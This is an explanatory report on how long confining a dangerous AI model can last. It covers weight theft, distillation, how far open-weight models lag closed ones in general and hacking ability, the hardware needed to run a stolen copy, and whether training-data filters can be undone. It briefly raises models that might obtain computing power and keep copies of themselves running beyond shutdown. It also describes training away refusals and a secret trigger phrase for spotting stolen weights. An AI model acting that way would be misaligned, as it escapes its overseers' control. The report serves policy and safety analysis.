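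Anthropic's August report describes one such unreleased model, Model 2, which the company uses only internally and calls "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Zvi reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general index of capability, it was only about a month ahead. A thief who took Model 2 would gain very little time if that index is the better guide, but the theft could be very valuable to a rival laboratory if the research test is.

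A state that stole a model's weights would have good reasons to keep the theft secret. If the theft became known, it would cause a diplomatic row and the victim would tighten its security, so the thief might never get another chance. Publishing the weights would also help the developer identify them as stolen. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model.

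Codebreaking would give a thief another reason to keep the theft of a model secret. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies threatened existing encryption, though not immediately. Foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a stolen model helped decrypt messages, the thief would want its targets to keep using the old encryption for as long as possible.

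If a state stole a model's weights, it would most likely keep them to itself rather than publish them. At first, nothing would change for nearly everyone else. The theft could still be very serious, because the state would have its own chips and spies and no obligation to keep the developer's safeguards.

The secret might not last, though. The thief would have to guard its copy against other states and its own staff, and intelligence agencies have a mixed record of keeping secrets. RAND lists several American agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security, and cites WikiLeaks' 2017 announcement that it had obtained a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools.

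A spy agency might keep a stolen copy secret for years, but an employee who believes that everyone should have the model would want to publish it, and could put the file on a torrent in an afternoon. Once the model is public, RAND sees no value in securing any particular copy. An activist who broke in from outside would also want to publish it, though Banerjee considers a successful theft by activists very unlikely. SL3 is the first level meant to stop employees, and the two companies reportedly sit at or just below it. The gap between SL3 and SL5 matters most if the concern is a rival government, but the weakness Anthropic conceded against sophisticated insiders is more worrying if the concern is public release.

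## How soon can others build an equal model without taking the weights?

Even SL5 security would not stop a competitor from training an equal model on its own chips. In 2026 the leading open-weight models arrived roughly two to six months after closed models (those whose weights are kept private) of similar general ability. For hacking ability, the delay was roughly four to seven months. A small laboratory that had to pay for its own training might wait years, but it doesn't need to if a richer company publishes the weights of an equal model first.

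### How fast training gets cheaper

A model that costs $500 million to train today will cost less to train next year. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more computation. Researchers also improve algorithmic efficiency, finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation.

Suppose the cost of reaching one fixed level of ability falls by a factor of g every year. If the first model cost C₀, then after t years an equal model costs

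C(t) = C₀ / g^t

A laboratory with a budget of B can afford the model once C(t) has fallen to B. Solving for the time gives

t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to an invented model that cost $500 million and to three laboratories that want to match it.

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Wait with $250 million | Wait with $50 million | Wait with $5 million |
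|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 3 months | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 2 months | 7 months | 1.1 years |

If the cost of building an equal model falls sixfold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's budget can build one about 15 months after the leader. Each further tenfold cut in budget adds the same delay. A rival with half the leader's budget is therefore only months behind, and one with a hundredth of it is a few years behind at most.

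Published estimates of g usually cover algorithmic efficiency alone. If a dollar also bought 40% more computation each year, g would rise from 3 to 4.2, and the laboratory with $5 million would wait 3.2 years instead of 4.2 years. A growing budget also shortens the wait. If the laboratory doubles its budget every year while costs fall threefold a year, it waits as long as it would with a fixed budget and costs falling sixfold a year.

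### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

The figures of 3 to 60 times a year that Barnett collects come from studies that measured different things. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues studied how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and found that the computation needed for a given quality of prediction fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into one scale of ability and estimated about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. That range is too wide to be much use for planning, since at 1 the cost never falls and at 50 the laboratory with $5 million waits 14 months.

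The highest figures, 16 to 60, come from a December 2025 study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works. The study estimates "catch-up" progress, which is how much less computation a later developer needs to match a level somebody has already reached. This is the right quantity for a confined model because a rival only has to match that model.

Catch-up progress should also be faster than other kinds, because a follower can read what others have published since and train on the answers of better models, while the leader had no better model to learn from. Measuring text prediction also misses much of what makes recent models useful, such as training them to reason through a problem or use tools. The low estimate is therefore probably too low for this purpose, though this doesn't show that 60 is correct.

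Individual developers can catch up using less computation than even the fastest estimate of progress implies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 142.0. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an updated version of its open-weight model R1 93 days later, and it scores 142.2. Epoch AI estimates that training took 33 trillion trillion arithmetic operations for Claude and 4 trillion trillion for R1, about an eighth as many. At the fastest estimated rate, a 60-fold fall per year, the computation needed would have fallen less than threefold in 93 days.

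DeepSeek didn't wait for everyone's methods to improve that much. It may already have had more efficient methods than Anthropic when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Outsiders' estimates for closed models are also rough. The formula describes an average trend, so it can greatly overstate how long one very skilled follower needs.

A follower can also make up for a cheaper model by spending more to run it. Barnett points out that developers can make reasoning models more capable by running them for longer. A model that is weaker in everyday use might therefore equal a better one on a task its holder is willing to pay extra for.

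### The leader gets cheaper training too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) separates two effects of this progress. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leading company, can train a better model than before with the same money.

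In the example above, with costs falling sixfold a year, the laboratory with $5 million matches the old model after 2.6 years. If the leader still spends $500 million on a model, by then it can build one that would have cost $50 billion at the start. The small laboratory therefore stays 2.6 years behind for as long as the leader spends a hundred times as much and costs keep falling at the same rate.

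A lasting lead helps the leader's business, but it doesn't stop others from building models that can do what the leader's older models could. A model that can help someone make a known pathogen is no less useful for that purpose because a better model exists elsewhere. The leader's newer model matters more in a contest such as hacking, because defenders may be able to use it.

The formula assumes that followers learn about the better methods. If the leaders keep their methods secret, followers have to rediscover them, hire people who know them or steal them, which takes time. The most direct way around the secrecy is to learn from a leader's model itself.

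### Distillation as a shortcut

Alpaca and Vicuna were cheap early examples of distillation, and a developer with a weaker model can do much the same on a larger scale. It sends questions and programming tasks to the stronger model through customer accounts, discards bad answers where it can check them, for example by running the code, and trains its own model on the rest.

If the developer charges $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost a follower $50,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. But the follower still needs a good model of its own to train on the answers, so distillation replaces only part of the work. If it reduced the total cost to a fifth, the laboratory with $5 million would save about 18 months at g = 3 and 5 months at g = 60. The saving at the higher rate is probably smaller, because estimates of catch-up progress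 may already include some distillation.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation uses much less computation than training from scratch. He said it lets China build much better models than its supply of chips would ordinarily allow, and he called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the leading American developers but can't make their models as good or better.

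A developer a few months behind the leader has a model about equal to the one the leader had a few months ago. If the leader confined that earlier model because it was dangerous, the follower can make the confinement pointless without ever taking the lead.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute because it sells access to closed models and distillation helps its cheaper competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei denied that this was his goal. The US administration had considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September China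 was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a follower's progress comes from distillation. They can't see its training data, and a model that sounds like Claude may have learned from text that Claude's customers posted online. DeepSeek's efficiency and a large distillation campaign would look similar in the table of computation and scores, because both produce a good model with little computation.

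Stopping distillation isn't easy either. A developer can close accounts that send suspiciously many questions, but as Martindale notes, a follower can buy conversations from third parties. A company that resells access to a model, for example, may hold many of the model's answers, and the developer may never learn who bought them.

### What distillation leaves behind

A rival that trains its model on a stronger model's answers can learn only from the answers it gets. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 block some dangerous requests, so a rival that asks for help with an attack mostly gets refusals. Its model can still learn general programming skills, which are useful for hacking, but the rival gets few examples of attacks to train it on.

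The answers also don't show how the developer made the model. A follower that relies on them may build a model that does well on tasks like those the answers cover but badly on unfamiliar ones. The follower needs to do its own research to surpass the original model.

Under strict confinement, only the developer's staff can use the model, and only for set tasks, so rivals have no answers to copy. If the developer sells even filtered access, rivals can start collecting answers on the first day. Strict confinement doesn't stop a rival from training an equal model in the ordinary way, but it removes a shortcut that Amodei thinks can bring followers within months of the leader.

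### How far behind are the followers?

The first equal model often comes from another large company that also keeps its weights private. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Epoch AI scored them 155.3 and 155.9 on its index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6, and Meta's Muse Spark reached 155.1 in April. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in each score, so four companies reached about the same level within nine weeks.

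The public could not download any of these models, because each company kept the weights private and ran the model on servers it controlled or rented. But a government or activist that wanted to steal weights had four targets instead of one, and excellent security at Anthropic would not have protected an equal model at Meta.

Open-weight models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best of them lagged the leading closed models by four months on average. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

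This result depends heavily on the "not significantly better" criterion. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that is probably still worse can therefore pass. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

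Six months is the closer estimate of when an equal model probably exists, but a developer that wants to be confident nobody outside has one yet should use four months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), is a more recent comparison that uses a different index. For each open-weight model, it counts back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score.

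| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 and matched Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so its lag had grown from 64 days to 93. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 was well ahead by then, with 368 points to Kimi's 337.

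A lag measured this way can be much shorter than the time a particular model stays unmatched. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in Raschka's comparison. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of machine-learning programming tasks called WeirdML, found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and that this same Llama model was the first to do so. The two comparisons use different tests, but they also measure different things. Raschka counts back from Llama to the newest closed model it matched, and OpenAI had already improved on GPT-4 by the time Llama came out.

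Open-weight models improve in jumps, and one release can overtake several older closed models at once. A closed model released just after a big jump may keep its advantage until the next one. So a closed model stays unmatched for at least as long as the lag at the release that finally matches it, and this time can be much longer. A developer deciding whether to confine a model should care about this time, but nobody can measure it until an equal model appears.

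The evidence doesn't clearly show that the lag is generally shrinking. Epoch AI's newer estimate of four months is slightly longer than its earlier average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data and reported a lag of four to eight months that had narrowed over two years. Estimates from these different methods differ by as much as the lag appears to have changed over time.

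### How soon do others catch up at hacking?

Models with similar general scores can differ greatly in the particular abilities that make a model dangerous. Hacking is the best-studied of these abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tests two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest normally need a specialist with ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

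AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network on their own, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't follow a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that wasn't among the best models at hacking in its time.

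AISI concluded from these results that the two models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models in most of 2025. AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had only a few such networks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

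The estimate also covers progress that was easier to match. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Axios wrote that it "rattled Silicon Valley" by coming close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. If Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, it did so 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, which matches Raschka's figure.

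Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the newest leading models in joint tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The main test, ExploitBench, starts from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack.

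Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a study of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never managed the hardest part, making V8 run code of the attacker's choice, while the best comparison models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 was still an advance for open-weight models, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

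These results fit the earlier estimate of four to seven months better than they seem to, because a follower only a few months behind can look very weak when the leaders make a large jump. CAISI had judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Kimi K3 results do show that more than three months after the April jump, the newest open-weight model was still far behind the American leaders on this test.

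The comparison is limited because the way the institutes had to host Kimi K3 meant they could run only some of their tests on it, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right way to compare abilities but isn't something ordinary customers can do. The institutes found that Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so the practical difference for an attacker who can only use what is publicly available was smaller than the scores suggest.

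The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weak hacking scores. This is plausible, because American companies' filters would block most answers about hacking from anyone copying their models, so a distilled model should be better at ordinary programming than at attacks. But Moonshot may also have spent less effort on hacking, or the American companies may have made discoveries that it hadn't yet matched. The test scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

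In a later measurement, open-weight models also lagged further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a separate index of hacking ability, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag averaged four months over the first five months of that year.

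### Do benchmarks understate the lag?

Public test scores probably overstate the general ability of open-weight models. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Training a model on questions like those in a well-known test raises its score faster than its usefulness.

Unusual tasks offer a partial check, since developers have less reason to prepare for them. In September 2026 Epoch AI tested how well models understood 60 photographs of furniture assembly, taken from three builds. Open-weight models were about seven months behind. One test can't settle the matter, but the result suggests that a four-month lag is too short an estimate for some skills.

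Equal scores don't guarantee equal usefulness either. DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview by only four months. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if the paper is roughly right, R1 was further behind in practice than its scores implied, and followers have since become more useful even though the lag in Epoch AI's index hasn't shrunk.

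Cloutier and colleagues also warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for the whole history, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Once the best models answer nearly every question in an old test, a follower can reach almost the same score without being equally good. On a very hard new test, all the older models score close to zero, so the scores don't show which of them was ahead.

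The starting date also makes the lag look shorter. Raschka and Epoch AI can only count from models with public scores, but companies may have better private models. Suppose a company finishes a dangerous model in January, confines it, and releases it in April. If an equal open-weight model appears in August, the published lag is four months, even though the equal model came seven months after the company confined its own. If the company never releases or reports the model, it doesn't appear in the measurements.

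Other errors may make the lag look longer than it is. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. A skilled group that downloads the weights can adapt the model to hacking and keep trying different ways of running it for as long as it likes, so it may be able to do more with the model than a standard test shows.

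Given these errors, six months seems a better guess than four for general ability, and six or seven months is reasonable for hacking. These are averages from a period when several companies were willing to publish very capable models. They are weak evidence about biological weapons or other dangers, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

### What if the followers stop publishing?

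By the formula, the laboratory with $5 million would wait one to four years. The measured lag is much shorter because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek train expensive models and then publish the weights. So the wait for a laboratory with little money depends less on how fast costs fall than on whether a well-funded laboratory behind the leaders publishes its weights.

A follower may also publish a model but hold back some of its abilities. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking-related material from the model's training but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5%.

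Nobody outside Moonshot has verified those figures. Even if they are accurate, the precautions removed only part of the ability, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than Kimi K3. Finding and exploiting flaws in software takes a lot of ordinary programming skill, and a company that sells a programming model can't remove that skill.

A company that keeps its weights private also can't stop others from releasing theirs. On Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed leader, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. If every Chinese developer had kept its weights private, the public would still have had a model of Ergo's level, but the lag behind the closed leader would have roughly doubled.

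## What can someone do with a copy outside its developer's control?

The argument against confining a single copy assumes that an unconfined copy can do whatever the confined one was stopped from doing. That assumption is mostly true when the harm takes only a few good answers from the model, because someone with a copy can run even a very large model on 16 rented chips. It is less true when the work needs thousands of instances at once, which only a large company or a state can run. Whoever holds the copy also gets only the file, not the developer's staff, private tools or next model. But the developer can no longer see or stop what they do with it.

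### Why running a model takes so few chips

Training a model takes far more graphics processors (GPUs) than running it, 10,000 or 100,000 compared with only a few by Barnett's figures, because training involves far more text. During training, the model makes a prediction for each of trillions of tokens, and the training program uses the errors to adjust the weights. To answer a question, the model only has to make predictions for a few thousand tokens, with no adjustment of the weights.

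A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per token for every weight in use, while running takes two. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens and somebody then asks it for an answer of 2,000 tokens. The training took

(6 × 30 trillion) / (2 × 2,000) = 45 billion

times as much computation as the answer. The developer needs thousands of GPUs to finish the training within months, and whoever gets a copy of the file skips that step entirely.

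One modern GPU could do the arithmetic for a single answer fairly quickly, but it can't run a large model alone because the model doesn't fit in its memory.

### How much memory a large model needs

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest known open-weight model at its release, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and Moonshot's older Kimi K2 at 1 trillion.

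Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre GPU, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so someone with a copy of the weights needs at least 10 H200s to fit them all in GPU memory.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | H200 GPUs needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 |
| 2.5 | 0.9 terabytes | 7 |

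These are minimums, because the GPUs also need memory for the text the model is working on. In July 2026 a user posted on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page about running Kimi K3 on 16 H200s, in two servers of eight. The file was 1.56 terabytes, somewhat larger than the simple calculation gives. Each GPU held about 103 gigabytes of weights and had 8 gigabytes set aside for text in progress.

A holder can get by with less hardware by rounding the weights further, as hobbyists did with LLaMA. Going from 8 bits per weight to 4 lowers performance only slightly. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it cuts the minimum memory for one large language model from 646 to 370 gigabytes and lowers the model's average score on 11 tests from 78.95 to 78.19. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits and fits on a single server with eight H200 GPUs. Rounding to 2.5 bits probably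 does more damage, but a holder may accept a slightly worse model.

The holder can also keep part of the model in a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory but slower, so answers would take longer. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 groups of weights called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token. According to NVIDIA (2026), it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* therefore proposes running it on second-hand servers with some help from GPUs.

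### How one instance compares with thousands

On the 16 H200s, Kimi K3 generated 16.8 tokens a second when it handled one request, so a 2,000-token answer would take two minutes. With 54 requests at once, it generated about 147 tokens a second in total, or 12.7 million a day.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 of the same GPUs and uses them all this way.

| | Holder with 16 GPUs | Laboratory with 100,000 GPUs |
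|---|---|---|
| Instances | 1 | 6,250 |
| Requests at once | 54 | 337,500 |
| Tokens a day | 12.7 million | 79 billion |

The laboratory would do as much work in 84 minutes as the small holder does in a year. In practice its advantage would be even larger, because it can use its chips more efficiently. The cloud company Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more closely connected chips. The user with 16 GPUs expected newer GPUs to be substantially faster, and the total speed was still rising at 54 requests.

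Whether this difference matters depends on the task. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon, and some help when a step goes wrong, needs at most a few hundred answers, which one instance can write in a day. If the model can produce correct answers and does not refuse, a laboratory's 6,249 additional instances do not protect against this use.

Hacking many targets takes more computation. Suppose one attempt to break into a company uses a million tokens, so the small holder can make about 13 attempts a day. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the holder breaks into more than one company a day. If one in 10,000 succeeds, the first success takes the holder more than two years on average, compared with about three hours for the laboratory.

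The difference matters even more for AI research, where a rival might want thousands of instances to test ideas continuously. A holder with 16 GPUs would also have little computing power left to run the experiments. But a state that steals a model may have its own large data centres, so hardware limits a criminal group much more than a government.

Money is less of an obstacle. At an assumed $5 an hour per GPU, renting 16 GPUs costs $1,920 a day, or about $58,000 a month. Most hobbyists can't pay that for long, but a criminal group or a small company could. Barnett also thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small for governments to monitor. He warns that future models might obtain computing power and keep copies of themselves running without any human holder, which would make them extraordinarily hard to shut down.

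### What the developer can no longer do

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the controls that a developer has over a model while hosting it but loses over any downloaded copy. If a customer starts using a hosted model to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network, the developer can notice the unusual requests, limit how many the customer sends, and close the account. It can then check its records to see what the customer did and whether other accounts were involved. If the customer got past a filter through clever wording, the developer can fix the filter for everybody the same day.

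When the same person runs a downloaded copy, the developer receives no requests, has no account to close, and can't repair the filter. If the developer later decides that the model was too dangerous to offer, it can retire its own instances, but the downloaded copy will work as long as somebody has hardware to run it.

Someone with a copy can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Thousands of such versions of open-weight models are already available on Hugging Face, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel.

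A developer's safety tests are less informative once other people can change the model. As Toh and Jain point out, the developer tests one particular version. Others can then modify it, combine it with other models or connect it to new tools, and nobody has to test the result before using it. If the original passed because it refused dangerous requests, a modified version might fail.

Toh and Jain want regulators to keep the most capable models off public download sites. They list the controls a developer loses over a downloaded copy, but don't show how much harm those controls prevented. Criminals reportedly used ChatGPT for fraud even though OpenAI could watch and ban them. A developer that rarely checks its records loses less when a copy leaves its control than one that checks them carefully. An uncontrolled copy removes more protection if the original is strictly confined than if it is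 hosted in the ordinary way, because strict confinement keeps the public from sending any requests.

### What the file leaves out

A thief who takes a model's weights avoids hosted filters such as those on Fable 5, but also lacks some of what makes the model useful. A company's best results may depend on private software that lets the model search documents, run programs and check its own work, or on data that nobody else has. To have the model work for hours on its own, the thief has to build such software or use what is publicly available.

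Even getting a model to run can take skill. The user with 16 H200s first tried vLLM, a popular free program for running models. Each GPU should have held about 98 gigabytes of weights, but a fault in the program raised this to 130, which left too little memory to run the model. Spreading the model over 32 GPUs barely helped. Another free program, SGLang, worked after the user fixed two setup problems.

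Moonshot wanted people to run Kimi K3, and instructions for doing so were public. Somebody who stole the weights of a secret model would have no public instructions and might have to write the program that runs it. This would probably stop most amateurs, but it wouldn't for long stop a state or a rival laboratory, which can hire engineers who have done similar work.

The staff who made the model also stay with the developer. They know which experiments failed, how they prepared the training data and what they plan to try next. Someone with a copy can modify it, but needs much of this knowledge to build a better model. Because the developer keeps releasing successors, a copy of last year's best model is a poor way to compete with it, though the copy may still be good enough for fraud or hacking.

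### How old weights can become more capable

People can learn to get more out of a released model even though the weights in the file don't change. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, hardly anyone outside the leading laboratories knew how to train a language model to reason at length before answering. By February 2025, researchers had published about 1,000 worked examples that could be used to train an existing model to do this at very little cost. Anyone who still had the Llama file could then improve it in a way that nobody could have tested for when Meta released it.

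This hardly mattered in that case, because DeepSeek had published R1, which already reasoned this way and was much cheaper to run. Newer open-weight models will often make an old copy obsolete before better methods make it dangerous. An old copy matters more if developers who trail the leaders stop publishing their best models, since the public would have nothing newer to switch to.

Testing a model before release shows only what people can get it to do at the time. If the model falls just short of a dangerous ability, a better method might give it that ability a year later. A developer that hosts the model can test it again and withdraw it, but one that has published the weights can't withdraw them and can only hope that defences have also improved.

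### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, which stay on the developer's servers, and can train away its refusals. But they can't extract facts the model never learned, so if the developer removes dangerous material from the training data, every copy will lack that knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology, aiming for a model with ordinary biology knowledge but none related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a second check, so they stayed in the training data. A small AI model then classified the rest and removed those too closely related to biological weapons. Filtering took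 less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the main dataset.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version that didn't show the choices together. On the second version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

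The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on related scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Models from which the researchers had tried to remove the knowledge after training resisted for less than a tenth as long.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a very large amount" of training in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand more. They think good training material may be harder to find, since the collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Really dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

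The filter also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the test. Another safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes such material, helped prevent this, but none of their defences withstood extra training combined with supplied passages. A holder who has the dangerous documents could read them without the model, but the filter offers the least protection against one who needs help to understand them.

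### Do these filters hold up in larger models?

Two studies from 2026 differ on how much protection filtering gives. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods worked better as the models got larger.

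*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and developers usually publish their weights. The team trained such models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on data that excluded proteins from viruses. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, again with a larger effect in larger models. But training them on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, using at most about $80 of GPU time for the largest model.

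Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the protection in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. If they are right, filtering mainly stops people who lack the data or don't know how to train a model. That group may still be large, but it doesn't include well-funded laboratories or states.

It is hard to tell what would happen in a model as large as Kimi K3, which has more than 900 times as many parameters as the largest one in either study. As model size increased, the retraining needed to undo the filter, measured as a share of the original training, fell in Rathi and Radford's experiments but rose in those of Maiwald and colleagues. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a case in which one version of filtering didn't work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It also raises the possibility that models could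 develop dangerous abilities from harmless data, which would leave a filter with nothing obvious to remove.

Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking than to biology. A developer can leave out many papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good programming assistant, but repairing a security flaw often takes the same knowledge as exploiting it. That may be why Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro removed only part of its hacking ability.

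The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still counts filtering among the most durable defences available, and recommends combining it with others. This is reasonable, because the alternatives are even easier to remove. But developers often confine a model because they want to use its dangerous ability themselves, for example to find flaws in their own software, and filtering would take that ability away from them too.

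O'Brien and colleagues suggest a possible way around this: keeping the sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users of a hosted model can reach. Maiwald and colleagues describe another, a training method that concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, so the developer can remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete version for itself. Either approach would make an open release safer, but a thief could still take the database or the complete model.

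## How long does confinement last when several parties hold the model?

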